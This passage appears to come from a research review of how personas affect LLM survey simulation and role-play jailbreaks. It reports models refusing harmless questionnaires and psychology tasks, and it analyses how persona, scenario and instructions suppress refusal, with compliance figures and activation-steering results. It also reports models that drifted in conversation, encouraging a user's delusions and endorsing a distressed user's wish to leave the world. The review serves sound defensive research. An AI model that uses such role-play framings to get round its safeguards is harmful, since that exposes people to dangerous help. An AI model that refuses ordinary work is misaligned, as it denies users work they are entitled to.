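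Jang and colleagues then put the simulated citizens into discussions of six. About half of them changed sides over three rounds, and the groups reached nearly the same positions when members could not see one another's arguments. Repeating a citizen's starting position in the prompt greatly reduced these changes. In a related test, the researchers gave simulated citizens an argument against their current position and labelled it as something they had said earlier. Between 81 and 93% switched sides. The citizens' positions thus depended heavily on the words the prompt attributed to them. The researchers note that some of this may be obedience, because a model can interpret a restated position as an instruction.

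Other studies also find that personas change answers without reliably improving them. Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents*, asked two small models the same questions with and without a persona of eight attributes. The persona did not clearly improve the answers overall. It barely affected most questions but increased errors on a few questions and for some small groups. Tan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can Persona-Prompted LLMs Emulate Subgroup Values?*, asked models only for the most common answer in various groups in Singapore, so a lack of variety in the models' answers could not lower their scores. GPT-4.1 was right 57.4% of the time. Training smaller models on some groups' answers made them more accurate on groups they had not seen, which suggests that some errors come from missing or poorly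 used knowledge.

A model could take on a character completely and still have a poor idea of what that character thinks, so these failures don't prove that models adopt personas only superficially. The changes of side are better evidence of shallow adoption than the inaccurate percentages, because a person with stable views should not abandon them so easily. The loss of variety is compatible with several accounts. "Republican" might select one stereotyped speaker, as in the single-speaker account, or the Assistant might have one idea of a Republican, as in the second-order account. Refusals can be more informative, because a respondent who declines to answer may be following the character's rules or the Assistant's.

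### Refusals inside surveys

Models simulating survey respondents sometimes refuse ordinary questionnaires. Sharma, Mampally and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Coherence*, had models complete a 20-item scale of abortion stigma three times as each of 627 women, who differed in age, race, education, religion and reproductive history. Llama-3.1-8B was the only model that repeatedly refused the whole questionnaire. It did so at least once for 107 women (17%), and all three times for 17 of them. Four other models, including the larger Llama-3.1-70B, gave usable answers for all 627.

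The refusals were more common for women aged 15 to 18, those who had not finished high school, the very religious and those whose race was listed as "Other". Sharma and colleagues combined the attributes largely at random, though they excluded or limited unlikely combinations, so the uneven rates suggest that the persona itself affected refusal. The rates do not show whether the persona or the Assistant was refusing. A very religious woman might decline to discuss an abortion, which would fit the single-speaker account. The Assistant might also decline because a question about abortion appeared next to a minor's age.

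Refusals remove some people from the simulated sample more often than others, which researchers can easily overlook. Kumagae and Kaneko, for example, treated any answer they could not match to an option as missing, including refusals. This rule makes sense for measuring opinions, but it hides any effect of the persona on refusal.

Zahraei, Tur and colleagues (2026), in *How Safety Training Suppresses Cultural Knowledge in LLMs*, asked what opinion a model might have given if it had not refused. They put 864 survey questions about 16 countries in the Middle East and North Africa to 26 models. Twenty-nine of the questions concerned topics that safety training often targets, such as domestic violence and the acceptance of gay people. The models with full post-training refused these questions 23.9% of the time, compared with 12.4% for harmless questions, such as those about the importance of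 family.

When a model refused, Zahraei and colleagues looked at the probabilities it had assigned to the valid answers just before it produced its first token. They scaled these to add up to 1 and compared the resulting average with the real survey. On a score where 1 is a perfect match, the withheld answers averaged 0.718 and the answers models gave freely averaged 0.690. They call this the "alignment veto", meaning that safety training stops the model from giving a fairly accurate answer it has already formed.

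The gap is small. When the researchers extended the analysis to 222 sensitive questions, the average gap vanished, although the full distributions still favoured the withheld answers. The probabilities for a single question also shift when the options are relabelled, so the method is informative only over many questions. Better evidence for the veto comes from an experiment on one model, Tulu-3-8B. The researchers found questions that the model refused for one country but answered for another, then copied activations from the answered case into the refused one. This turned a refusal into an answer in 42 of 48 cases, while the reverse turned an answer into a refusal in only seven.

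If this is right, opinion and refusal are partly separate even in a survey. The persona or country named in the question helps determine the answer, and a further process determines whether the model gives it. This is more like a filter on every character's words than a single speaker whose beliefs and refusals change together. The filter may still depend on the character, since the copied activations came from the same question about a different country.

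Zahraei and colleagues also compared three ways of asking the 29 sensitive questions in English. On average, the 26 models refused 21.8% of the time when the prompt named no nationality, 24.1% when it told them to imagine being a citizen of a particular country, and 17.6% when it asked how an average citizen of that country would respond. The last two prompts both name a nationality, so the difference between them comes from speaking as the person instead of reporting on that person. The models refused most often when told to imagine being a citizen, which suggests that leaving the Assistant persona does not always make refusal less likely. In Arabic, Persian and Turkish, however, the refusal rates for the last two prompts were almost the same, at about 16%.

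Some of the extra refusals under a persona may be classifier errors. Human reviewers read 500 responses that the automatic classifier had labelled as refusals and found a usable answer in 136 of them. In one recurring pattern, the model abandoned the persona and answered as an AI assistant, sometimes still giving a number. The classifier could mistake this for a refusal. Because a persona prompt gives the model a character to abandon, such mistakes could account for part of the small rise in refusals from 21.8% to 24.1%. The pattern also shows that the Assistant can return in the middle of a survey, which is easier to explain if the persona never fully replaced it.

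### Psychology experiments in which personas reduced refusal

A persona had the opposite effect in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (Bose, 2026), which repeated classic psychology experiments with language models as participants. One was the minimal-group experiment, in which psychologists divide people on trivial grounds, such as whether they prefer paintings by Klee or Kandinsky, and ask them to share out points between their own group and the other. People typically favour their own group. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B often declined to share out the points.

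Bose ran the task with no persona and with two opposite ones. One sentence described an agreeable person who is warm, cooperative and fond of group harmony. The other described a disagreeable person who is skeptical, independent and comfortable disagreeing with others. Some prompts named the experiment and others presented it as a routine task. Some used the original groups and others used invented groups that a coin flip had assigned. The model refused at these rates, with 160 trials for each figure:

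| Version of the task | No persona | Agreeable | Disagreeable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original groups, experiment unnamed | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
| Original groups, experiment named | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Invented groups, experiment unnamed | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Invented groups, experiment named | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

The agreeable and disagreeable personas both reduced refusal in every version, with much the same effect. In other experiments, they moved the same model in opposite directions. When another participant asked for a costly favour, for instance, the model agreed every time under the agreeable persona and almost never under the disagreeable one. The persona's content therefore determined the model's choice in that task, even though either persona reduced refusal.

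This is the closest behavioural link between opinion simulation and role-play attacks. The personas resemble those used in surveys, and neither sentence tells the model to ignore rules or portrays someone who ignores them. Yet they led the model to do something it would otherwise have declined to do, which is what an attacker wants from a character. The departure account predicts this pattern if leaving the Assistant lowers refusal and the character's content shapes the model's choices.

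The experiment cannot show that simply having an identity matters, because both personas also described a personality and an attitude towards other people. The task was about treating groups differently, so these details could have given the model a basis for sharing out the points, or made the request look more like an exercise. Bose proposes a persona that consists only of a name. A control prompt with an unrelated sentence of the same length would also help, since both personas made the prompt longer.

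Without a persona, naming the experiment in the prompt also changed refusal rates, raising them from 14.4% to 23.8% for the original groups but lowering them from 19.4% to 10.0% for the invented ones. Bose suggests the name made it clearer that the invented groups were part of a harmless exercise. A persona might work the same way, by signalling that the model is taking part in a simulation. That would support the task-framing account, in which the identity itself has little effect.

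The findings of Zahraei and colleagues are a further reason not to generalise from two personas. Across many more models, they found that national identities slightly increased refusal on average. Several differences between the studies could explain the disagreement. A nationality can make a question about religion or sexuality more sensitive, whereas an agreeable temperament adds nothing sensitive to a task about sharing points. Bose also ran the minimal-group task on only one model, which refused a request that most people would consider harmless. A persona that overcomes this kind of excessive caution may not affect how a model responds to dangerous requests.

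A good first test of the competing explanations would be to give the model a persona consisting only of a name. If the name reduced refusal as much as the two personality descriptions did, the traits in those descriptions could not be the main cause. If it had no effect, the traits or the instructions they imply would be more likely explanations. Repeating the test with nationalities and with scrupulously law-abiding characters would show whether the details of a character can cancel or reverse the effect of having an identity.

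## What the persona contributes to a role-play attack

A role-play attack combines a dangerous request with a character, a scenario and instructions, so any of these parts could explain why it succeeds.

### Taking an attack apart

Chowdhury and colleagues wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into a persona, a scenario that frames the request, and closing instructions about the task and the form of the answer. The personas were a threat analyst, a colonel in military intelligence, a security tester who simulates attackers, and an analyst of historical security breaches. Including or omitting each part gives eight versions of every prompt, from the bare request to the full role-play. They tested all eight on 457 harmful requests from two standard collections, AdvBench and HarmBench, and kept the wording and order of the included parts the same.

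Each request also had a harmless counterpart with the same topic, grammatical form and output format. For example, the counterpart to a request for help breaking into a house might be a request for help securing it. The models were Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-14B. An automatic judge classified each answer as a refusal, as harmful compliance (concrete help towards a harmful goal) or as neither.

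Averaged over the four models, adding the persona to the other two parts raised harmful compliance by 12.4 percentage points. Adding the scenario to the instructions raised it by 38.4 points, and adding the instructions to the scenario raised it by 53.7. These figures make the persona look weaker than it is, because it joined a prompt that already worked most of the time. The averages for Llama, Gemma and Qwen2.5 allow a fairer comparison:

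| Parts around the request | Harmful compliance | Refusal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.9% | 78.0% |
| Persona | 17.7% | 73.3% |
| Scenario | 19.3% | 64.0% |
| Instructions | 26.4% | 64.6% |
| Persona and scenario | 50.5% | 23.6% |
| Persona and instructions | 50.9% | 40.3% |
| Scenario and instructions | 65.8% | 23.7% |
| All three | 80.2% | 4.4% |

The full role-play raised harmful compliance by 66 points. Averaged over the six possible orders of adding its three parts to the prompt, the persona accounts for about 15 of those points, the scenario for 24 and the instructions for 27. Added to a prompt that already contains the other two parts, the persona raises compliance by 14.4 points, the scenario by 29.3 and the instructions by 29.7.

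The persona's effect depends heavily on the rest of the prompt. Alone, it raised harmful compliance by only 3.7 points, but the increase was 24.5 points when it was added to the instructions and 31.2 when it was added to the scenario. Part of this difference could be a floor effect, since a model that is far from complying needs a large push before its answers change. The pattern also holds for odds, which allow for that. The persona multiplied the odds of harmful compliance by about 1.3 when alone and by about 4.3 when the scenario was present.

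The persona was also better at removing refusals than at producing harmful answers. Combining the persona with the scenario left a refusal rate of 23.6%, almost the same as combining the scenario with the instructions, but the persona combination produced 15 points less harmful compliance. The remaining answers were neither refusals nor harmful. Some discussed the topic safely, for example, and others had too little detail to help anyone. Apparently the instructions get the model to supply usable detail once it has stopped refusing. If role-play attacks share a mechanism with opinion simulation, it would affect the refusals, so the persona matters more to this question than its 12.4 points suggest.

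None of the four accounts fits these results exactly. The scenario and instructions led to harmful answers about two-thirds of the time without a character, which counts against the single-speaker account. Under the task-framing account, the character should hardly matter, but adding the persona to the scenario cut refusal from 64.0% to 23.6%. That drop may still fit the account, because the persona text also described an assignment and all four professions give the speaker a reason to discuss attacks. None of the characters was a rule-breaker or a survey respondent.

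The persona's effect is also the least certain of the three. The judge marked 16% of its classifications as uncertain. If those answers, and every answer classed as neither, were reclassified in whichever way changed the result most, the persona's effect of 12.4 points could fall anywhere from −26.5 to +46.3. The scenario's effect would still be at least 9.9 points and the instructions' effect at least 17.9. Real errors are unlikely to be so one-sided, but only the persona's effect could change sign because of them.

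A more villainous character might not contribute more to the attack. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) found that models consistently portray antagonists less faithfully than benevolent characters. They had the most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness, which the paper attributes to safety training. That training evidently still affects models when they are told to play a bad person.

### The harm signal between the request and the answer

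The matched pairs also made it possible to follow the difference between harmful and harmless requests through the model. Let r be the mean activation for harmful requests minus the mean for their harmless counterparts, without role-play. Let d be the same difference when the requests appear inside the role-play prompt. Chowdhury and colleagues measured how much of r survives in d:

score = (d · r) / |r|² = (|d| / |r|) × cos(d, r)

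A score of 1 means that the difference is as strong along the original direction as it was without role-play, and a score of 0 means that it has no component in that direction. If r = (4, 0) and d = (1, 2), the score is 4/16, or 0.25, even though d is more than half as long as r.

They call this score harmfulness retention when they calculate it over the tokens of the request, and refusal transfer when they calculate it over the tokens that open the assistant's turn, which are the last ones the model reads before it writes.

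For AdvBench requests that a model refused when asked plainly but not under role-play, retention in the late layers was 0.75 to 0.80, while transfer was only 0.09 to 0.14. When the model still refused under role-play, transfer was 0.26 to 0.30. Retention was similar in both groups, so the strength of the signal at the request did not distinguish requests the model refused under role-play from those it didn't. These ranges cover three models and exclude Qwen3 because it never refused under the full role-play. Retention also exceeded transfer on HarmBench, in Llama-3.1-70B, in Qwen3 with its reasoning mode on, and with role-play prompts generated by another program.

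Most of the loss is in the length of the vector difference between harmful and harmless requests. In Llama, this vector kept 99% of its length at the request but only 29% at the start of the answer. Its cosine with the original direction was 0.81 and 0.47 at those two positions.

Some of this pattern is expected, because a token's activation depends only on the text up to that point. Instructions placed after a request therefore cannot weaken the signal within it. The persona comes before the request and could have weakened the signal, so the signal's persistence is more informative about the persona than about the instructions.

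The comparison was also flawed because the plain requests to Llama and both Qwen models came with a system message telling the model that it was a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. Removing this reminder of the Assistant persona might itself weaken refusal. Gemma does not accept system messages, so its two conditions did not have this difference, and it showed the same pattern, with scores of 0.80 and 0.11. The experiment with eight versions kept the system message constant.

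### Restoring refusal

To test whether the lost signal matters, the researchers added the missing difference, r − d, back to the activations at the start of the answer. At the best settings, Llama again refused every request under all four role-play prompts. The repair was less reliable elsewhere. Qwen2.5 with the threat analyst refused at most 71% of requests, and the repair had almost no effect on Qwen3 with the colonel. These results are upper limits because the researchers tested each repair on the same requests they used to build it.

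In a stricter test, they applied the edit to requests they had not used to build it. The edit moved the activations from the average for prompts containing one part, such as the scenario, towards the average for prompts without that part. When they used it to remove the scenario from a prompt that also had instructions but no persona, harmful compliance fell by 54.5 points in Llama and 71.7 in Gemma, but refusal of the harmless counterparts rose by 33.5 and 87.4 points. The edit therefore mostly made these two models more inclined to refuse whatever they were asked. In Qwen3, harmless refusals hardly increased, but harmful compliance fell by only 13.2 points.

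*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) describes a similar problem with a different attack, which supplies the opening of the model's answer. Adding a harmfulness direction restored 71 to 83% of refusals at best, while the model also refused 40 to 50% of harmless requests. A monitor that only read the same direction caught every harmful request without a false alarm. The model still had the information needed to tell harmful requests from harmless ones, but adding the direction to every request did not use that information.

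Removing the persona from the full role-play had a much smaller effect. Harmful compliance fell by 16.1 points in Gemma and 3.7 in Llama, and did not fall in either Qwen model.

Chowdhury and colleagues also looked for where each part of the request acts in Llama. They replaced the output of one component, such as an attention head (one of the parallel units within an attention step), with its output from the same request without that part. Replacing three heads in one layer undid much of the scenario's effect, reducing harmful compliance by 56.2 points. The instructions acted mainly through components in earlier layers. Replacing an MLP there reduced harmful compliance by 33.3 points, and replacing a different group of three heads reduced it by 29.5.

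When the same procedure was applied to the persona, no replacement at the sites chosen for the final test changed harmful compliance by more than about two points. The reverse edit had a larger effect in that test. Inserting outputs from the full role-play into a prompt without the persona cut refusal by up to 12.4 points. One explanation is that the scenario and instructions suppress refusal enough that removing the persona's contribution makes little difference.

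Role-play therefore does not work through a single switch in this model. That conclusion rests on one model and one of the four role-play prompts, and what the sites do is unclear. The scenario heads responded to whether the prompt asked the model to carry out an activity or analyse it, but they also responded to rewording that kept the meaning. Even before any edit, the judge found useful help in only 14% of answers to harmless requests under this prompt, so the experiment could hardly detect whether the edits made the model less useful for ordinary requests.

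### Recognising harm and refusing it

A signal that is present at the request but fades before the answer suggests that the model recognises harm and refuses it in separate steps. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides causal evidence for this. Steering models along the paper's harmfulness direction made them treat harmless instructions as harmful, while steering along its refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement of the request. According to the paper's summary, a model may also refuse a request it judges harmless without any steering.

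In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) used the harmfulness and refusal directions to compare attacks on Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. They measured harmfulness at the last token of the request and refusal at the tokens that follow it. The two directions largely coincide in middle layers but are nearly perpendicular in late layers, so an attack can affect one without the other. A well-known attack that assigns the model an unrestricted character suppressed refusal but left the harmfulness signal intact. An attack that rewrites the request in more innocent terms did the reverse, and one that hides the request in computer code suppressed both.

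The result of the character attack matches what Chowdhury and colleagues found with their professional personas. The rewriting attack is harder to explain, because the model complied even though its refusal direction was active. Evidently, that activity is not always enough to produce a refusal. Chua and colleagues used only one attack of each kind, and the character attack contains many instructions besides the character.

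They then extracted new directions from the answers themselves. Even after the rewriting attack had hidden the harm in the request, the models represented a harmful answer as harmful while writing it, but by then they had already begun to comply.

### A common direction for jailbreaks

Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) instead reported, in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, that effective attacks weaken the model's perception of harm. They studied 25 kinds of attack on four older chat models, including two versions of Vicuna. They repeated this claim in the version published in 2026.

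Much of the disagreement may come from where each study measured. Ball and colleagues measured the harm signal at the marker that closes the user's message. Chua and colleagues measured refusal at about that point, and Chowdhury and colleagues found the signal already weak just after it. The fall in perceived harm may therefore be partly a fall in refusal. Aware of this problem, Ball and colleagues repeated the analysis with a direction averaged over every token of the request and found smaller drops in three of the four models.

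The signal dropped most under attacks that bury the request among unrelated tasks or poems. An attack that gives the model an openly malicious character lowered the signal comparatively little in Qwen1.5-14B, yet succeeded on 97% of requests. Across attacks, the size of the drop did not predict success.

More strikingly, Ball and colleagues found that different kinds of attack shift a model's activations in similar directions. For each effective kind, they averaged the difference between a request's activations with and without the attack. These "jailbreak vectors" mostly had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6 with one another. They then repeated successful attacks while subtracting a vector from the model's activations, using vectors from both the same kind of attack and other kinds. Most vectors left fewer than 5% of the attacks successful, and none left more than 14%, compared with 57 to 71% for random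 vectors of the same length. If a vector from character attacks can block gibberish-string attacks, and vice versa, the two kinds may share a mechanism.

The shared baseline offers another explanation. Let m be the activation for the plain harmful request, and a and b the activations under two attacks. Both jailbreak vectors, a − m and b − m, contain −m. As with personas measured against the Assistant, this shared part alone can produce a cosine of 1/2, the middle of the range that Ball and colleagues observed. It could also explain why the vectors transfer. Subtracting one attack's vector from an activation x gives

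x − (a − m) = x − a + m

The edit adds back the activation of a plain harmful request, which these models usually refuse. A random vector does not control for this. A vector built from a harmless addition to the request, or from a failed attack, would be a better control because it would also subtract the plain request's activation. Ball and colleagues built vectors only from successful attacks. Their result shows that these attacks move the model away from a state in which it refuses, but the attacks may do so in different ways.

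In the Vicuna models, attacks that use an evil character also clustered together, separately from those that use fiction or restrict the style of the answer. A persona could therefore contribute something specific even if all successful attacks ultimately weaken refusal.

### Ordinary personalities and attack success

The personas in these attacks were chosen to suit a harmful request. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, tested characters much closer to those in surveys. They used five system prompts written for an earlier study of personality in language models, not for attacks, with one prompt for each of the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). They used three automated methods to generate attacks against seven open models with no persona, then reran the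 same attacks with each personality prompt in place.

Without an attack, no harmful request succeeded under any personality. This agrees with the small effect that Chowdhury and colleagues' personas had on their own. However, a test of 50 requests could miss a true success rate of up to about 6%, so it could also miss the slight weakening of refusal that the departure account predicts.

When combined with an attack, the same prompts sometimes had very large effects. The conscientious personality raised the success rate of one attack on Llama-2-7B from 2% to 58%. Another attack, on Llama-3.1-8B, succeeded 54% of the time with no persona but only 2% of the time under the most resistant personality. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of the 21 pairings of model and attack. Some of these increases may be due to chance, since the highest of five results will often exceed a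 single baseline even if personas have no effect, but chance cannot plausibly explain a rise of 56 points.

No trait was consistently safe or unsafe. The conscientious personality had a large effect on Llama-2-7B under one attack, but added 4 points under another and nothing under the third. The rise is also hard to reconcile with the single-speaker account, because a conscientious person should be more inclined to follow rules.

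To check whether the wording was responsible, Park and colleagues had GPT-4o paraphrase each personality prompt ten times and tested the paraphrases on Llama-2-13B with one attack. The order of the traits stayed the same, with openness making the model most vulnerable and agreeableness least, and the trait explained 74% of the variation in success. But the wording still mattered, since the original agreeable prompt lowered the attack's success rate from 14% to 6%, while its paraphrases raised it to 18% on average. Someone who tested only the original wording could have concluded that agreeableness protects the model.

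Everyday roles had effects of similar size. Park and colleagues took 15 role prompts from a public collection and tested them with the same model and attack. The philosophy tutor prompt raised attack success by 50 points, and the software performance engineer prompt lowered it by 10. Neither role is obviously connected with breaking rules, though the philosophy prompt encourages open-ended ethical discussion, which might make a harmful request seem more appropriate. The comparison had no neutral system prompt of the same length, so some of the changes could come from adding any text before the attack.

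Park and colleagues also trained a probe on the last activation before the answer to predict whether an attack would succeed. Across the five personalities and the default, the probe's average reading had a correlation of 0.94 with the attack success rate. A high correlation is unsurprising here, because a probe that predicts individual successes will tend to give higher readings to conditions with more of them. The probe was not trained on the 15 everyday roles, so the correlation of 0.61 on those roles is better evidence that different personas move the model along a common axis. Park and colleagues do not claim that this movement causes the attacks to succeed. They also did not ask the personalities opinion questions, so it is unknown whether the same movement would change a survey answer.

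## Directions for character traits and for the default Assistant

Park and colleagues fitted their probe to the outcomes of attacks, so it could detect only persona differences that mattered for attacks. Other researchers first find a direction for a character trait or for the default Assistant, then check whether it is related to harmful answers.

### Extracting a persona vector

A persona vector is a direction for a character trait, such as sycophancy (insincere flattery). Chen, Arditi and colleagues developed the method in 2025, and Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) describes it for general readers. The researcher gives a language model the name of a trait and a short description. The language model then writes pairs of opposing instructions, along with questions that might bring out the trait without asking for it. For the trait "impolite", one instruction is to be harsh and the other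 is to stay polite and respectful.

The model under study then answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction. Sharing the questions helps keep their subject matter out of the vector. Because models don't always do as they are told, another model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for the trait, and the researcher discards answers that don't match their instruction. For each remaining answer, the researcher averages the activations at one layer over all of the answer's tokens. The persona vector is then the difference in means, with h⁺ for the averages from answers that show the trait and h⁻ for those from answers that don't:

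v = mean of h⁺ − mean of h⁻

Researchers have since used this formula widely, for example on 53 traits in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026). To measure how strongly a trait is present in a new activation h, they project it onto the vector:

projection = (h · v) / |v|

Suppose the activations for sycophantic answers average (5, 1) and those for the other answers average (1, −2). The difference is v = (4, 3), which has length 5. An activation of (3, 2) has a projection onto v of 18/5, or 3.6, and (0, 1) has a projection of 3/5, or 0.6, so the first looks more sycophantic.

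Projections onto a trait's vector, taken before the model starts writing, can predict whether its answer will show the trait. Anthropic tested system prompts that ranged from discouraging a trait to encouraging it, and found that the vector was more active before answers that showed the trait. However, the prompts explicitly asked for different behavior, so the projection may partly reflect the instruction. A stricter test would hold the instruction fixed and check whether the projection still predicts which answers will show the trait.

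In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) adapted the method to base models, which have not learned to follow system prompts. They described a character named Alex in the third person and had the model continue a passage about what Alex would do. In OLMo-3-7B, usable vectors first appeared about 0.22% of the way through pretraining, though humour had barely emerged by the end. The earliest vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with those from the end of pretraining, but adding the early vectors to the finished chat model still strengthened the traits.

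These traits therefore do not depend on the Assistant persona, which develops much later. This fits the persona selection model and means that a base model answering a survey and a chat model under attack could use some of the same representations. The directions with a cosine of 0.3 are another example of different directions having much the same effect.

*Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophical study of what counts as an individual mind in a language model, points out that trait vectors are not at right angles to one another and that fine-tuning shifts several of them together. A vector labelled "evil" may therefore include some rudeness. Separate trait vectors also don't show how whole characters differ or where the Assistant stands among them.

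### A map of 275 roles

Lu and colleagues addressed this with Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They used Claude to help list 275 roles, including a gamer, an oracle and a hive, and to write five system prompts for each. They asked 240 questions under each prompt, such as how the model views people who take credit for others' work, and so collected 1,200 answers per role.

A judge model then labeled an answer as fully role-playing if it took on the character without mentioning being an AI, and as somewhat role-playing if it showed some of the role's attributes but still identified as an AI. For each role, the researchers averaged the activations of the two groups separately, so one role could produce two vectors. This left 377 to 463 vectors per model.

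The role vectors varied along relatively few dimensions. Explaining 70% of the variance between them took 4 principal components in Gemma, 8 in Qwen and 19 in Llama, out of thousands of possible dimensions. But these components explained only 19.4% to 33.6% of the variance in the models' ordinary chat answers. Most of the rest presumably reflects the answers' topics and wording.

The three models largely agreed on the first component, which runs from fantastical characters to Assistant-like ones, but agreed less on the others. In Qwen and Llama, the second component ran from swarms and hives to teenagers and amateurs, while Gemma's was different. Qwen's third component ran from caregivers and healers to hackers, saboteurs and smugglers. Of the leading components, it came closest to separating harmless characters from harmful ones, and it is at right angles to the first component. Llama's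 third component was only loosely similar to Qwen's, and Gemma's was almost unrelated.

How the answers were sorted may have influenced the first component. Many roles contributed one vector from answers that mentioned being an AI and another from answers that didn't, so the component may partly measure whether the text mentions being an AI. A second analysis makes this less worrying. Lu and colleagues extracted 240 trait vectors using opposing instructions, a method that does not divide answers in this way. The first component of these vectors also separated traits typical of the Assistant, such as calm and conscientious, from traits that developers would discourage, such as flippant and bitter.

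Nearly the same role components appeared in Gemma's base model, where the top three had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with their counterparts in the chat model. The researchers recorded the base model's activations while it read answers written by the chat model. The result therefore shows that the base model distinguishes these characters in much the same way, but not that it would play them in the same way. The vectors of Moskvoretskii and colleagues are better evidence on that point because their base models wrote the text.

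### Defining the Assistant Axis

The first component does not measure resemblance to the Assistant in every model. In Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier version of one of the three models, the default Assistant did not fall at either end of it. Lu and colleagues therefore defined the Assistant Axis directly:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default Assistant − mean of the fully role-playing vectors

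At the middle layer of each of the three main models, this direction had a cosine similarity above 0.71 with the first component. In Qwen, the traits at the Assistant end included transparent and grounded, and the traits at the other end included enigmatic and subversive.

Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, reproduced the Assistant axis in Qwen 3 32B with just 30 roles and 50 questions. Their axis had a cosine similarity of 0.964 with the original. They then repeated the procedure in 30 other languages. Similarity to the English axis averaged 0.743, ranging from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Two separate Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.886, so random variation explains only a small part of the difference. Errors in the translations, which a language model produced and nobody checked, could explain some more of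 it. Still, the model does not seem to have one Assistant direction for all languages, so English findings about moving away from the Assistant may not hold for a survey in Swahili.

The Assistant Axis captures only one of the ways roles differ. *The Granularity Axis* (2026) describes another direction, which orders social roles from micro to macro scale. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.23 in a small Qwen model and 0.35 in a small Llama model, and the ordering remained after the researchers removed the overlap.

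Zhong and Li found that the Assistant Axis is nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction in their smaller Llama and Qwen models, with cosines of −0.118 and −0.060. If moving along the axis changes how often a model refuses, the effect probably comes from later processing.

### Moving a model along the axis

Lu and colleagues first tested whether the axis affects behaviour by steering models away from the Assistant. They chose 50 roles close to the Assistant end, such as debugger and economist, and asked questions such as "What is your name?" In the role of an economist, Qwen answered that it came from a laboratory at Alibaba when unsteered, but that it was born in São Paulo when steered. Qwen was the model most likely to claim to be human, while Gemma tended to adopt nonhuman characters and Llama adopted human and nonhuman characters about equally often. Stronger steering made all three respond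 in a mystical, theatrical style.

The loss of the AI identity is not very surprising, because the role vectors came only from answers that did not mention being an AI, so the axis probably included that difference. The invented birthplaces and careers are more informative because they show that the model fills in the details of a character when it moves away from the Assistant persona.

Harmful requests provide a better test because harmfulness played no part in defining the axis. Lu and colleagues took 1,100 combinations of character and question from the persona attacks of Shah and colleagues. Without steering, the attacks produced harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5% for the questions alone. Steering towards the Assistant greatly reduced the harmful answers, and Lu and colleagues later developed this into a defence they call activation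 capping.

Refusals rose only slightly, and only in some models. More often, the model still engaged with the question but gave a harmless answer. For instance, when Llama was told to play a violent eco-extremist and asked how to disrupt businesses that harm the environment, its unsteered answer included vandalism, while its steered answer suggested boycotts. This looks more like a change in what the character is willing to recommend than like a refusal mechanism switching back on. It fits the departure and single-speaker accounts better than the task-framing account, because the scenario and instructions stayed the same.

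Steering away from the Assistant had a much weaker effect, raising the rates of harmful answers only slightly, but these were already high and could not rise much further. Yoo and colleagues found the same asymmetry with a lower starting rate. They tested a well-known character attack in nine languages, and without steering it produced clear help with the harmful request 51.1% of the time. Steering towards the Assistant cut this to 22.9%, while steering away raised it only to 57.7%. Moving further from the Assistant evidently adds little once a prompt has established a harmful character.

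Lu and colleagues compared steered answers mainly with unsteered ones. Steering equally strongly in a random direction might also have disrupted some attacks, although it would be less likely to produce sensible, harmless answers. Their experiment shows that steering along the axis affects role-play jailbreaks, but they did not ask the steered models any survey questions, so it does not show whether the same steering would change a simulated Republican's opinions.

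The axis has some meaning even in a model that never learned to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered the base versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it as the models completed sentences such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant produced more therapists and consultants, more speakers who called themselves friendly or helpful, and fewer with a religious purpose. The Assistant seems to inherit much from the kinds of helpful people the base model already represents, so an ordinary helpful human professional might be close to the Assistant on this axis.

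### Drift during a conversation

Models can also move away from the Assistant when nobody asks them to play a character. Lu and colleagues had other language models act as users in 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with up to 15 turns per conversation. The three models stayed near the Assistant end when helping with code and mostly stayed there when helping with writing. They drifted away in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical discussions about AI. In separate case studies of models that were drifting, Qwen encouraged a user's delusions, and Llama endorsed a distressed user's wish to leave the world behind.

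A model's position on the axis depended mostly on the user's latest message. The content of that message alone predicted 53 to 77% of the variance in where the next answer fell, but only about 10% of the variance in how far it had moved since the previous answer. Requests for practical instructions or technical explanations kept the model near the Assistant, while emotional confessions and demands that the model reflect on its own nature moved it away.

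This also happened after a role-play attack. Lu and colleagues told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, which moved it far from the Assistant. Questions about the broker's background moved it further away, while requests for explanations brought it back. After several explanations, Qwen was back in its normal range and refused the next harmful request in half of the runs, although it had consistently answered earlier ones.

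A persona can therefore weaken even while its description remains in the conversation. Survey questions are short and well defined, like the requests that brought the broker back, so a long questionnaire might gradually return a simulated respondent to the Assistant. Questions about the respondent's life might have the opposite effect. A researcher could test this by measuring the position on the axis after every answer and varying the order of the questions.

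### Angels, demons and distance

If moving away from the Assistant weakens refusal by itself, characters further from it should give more harmful answers. Lu and colleagues tested this in two-turn conversations. In the first turn, they assigned the model one of the 275 roles and asked it one of ten unrelated questions, which made 2,750 openings. After each opening, they asked 440 harmful questions, one per conversation. The model's position on the axis during the first turn correlated with its rate of harmful answers in the second turn (r = 0.39 to 0.52).

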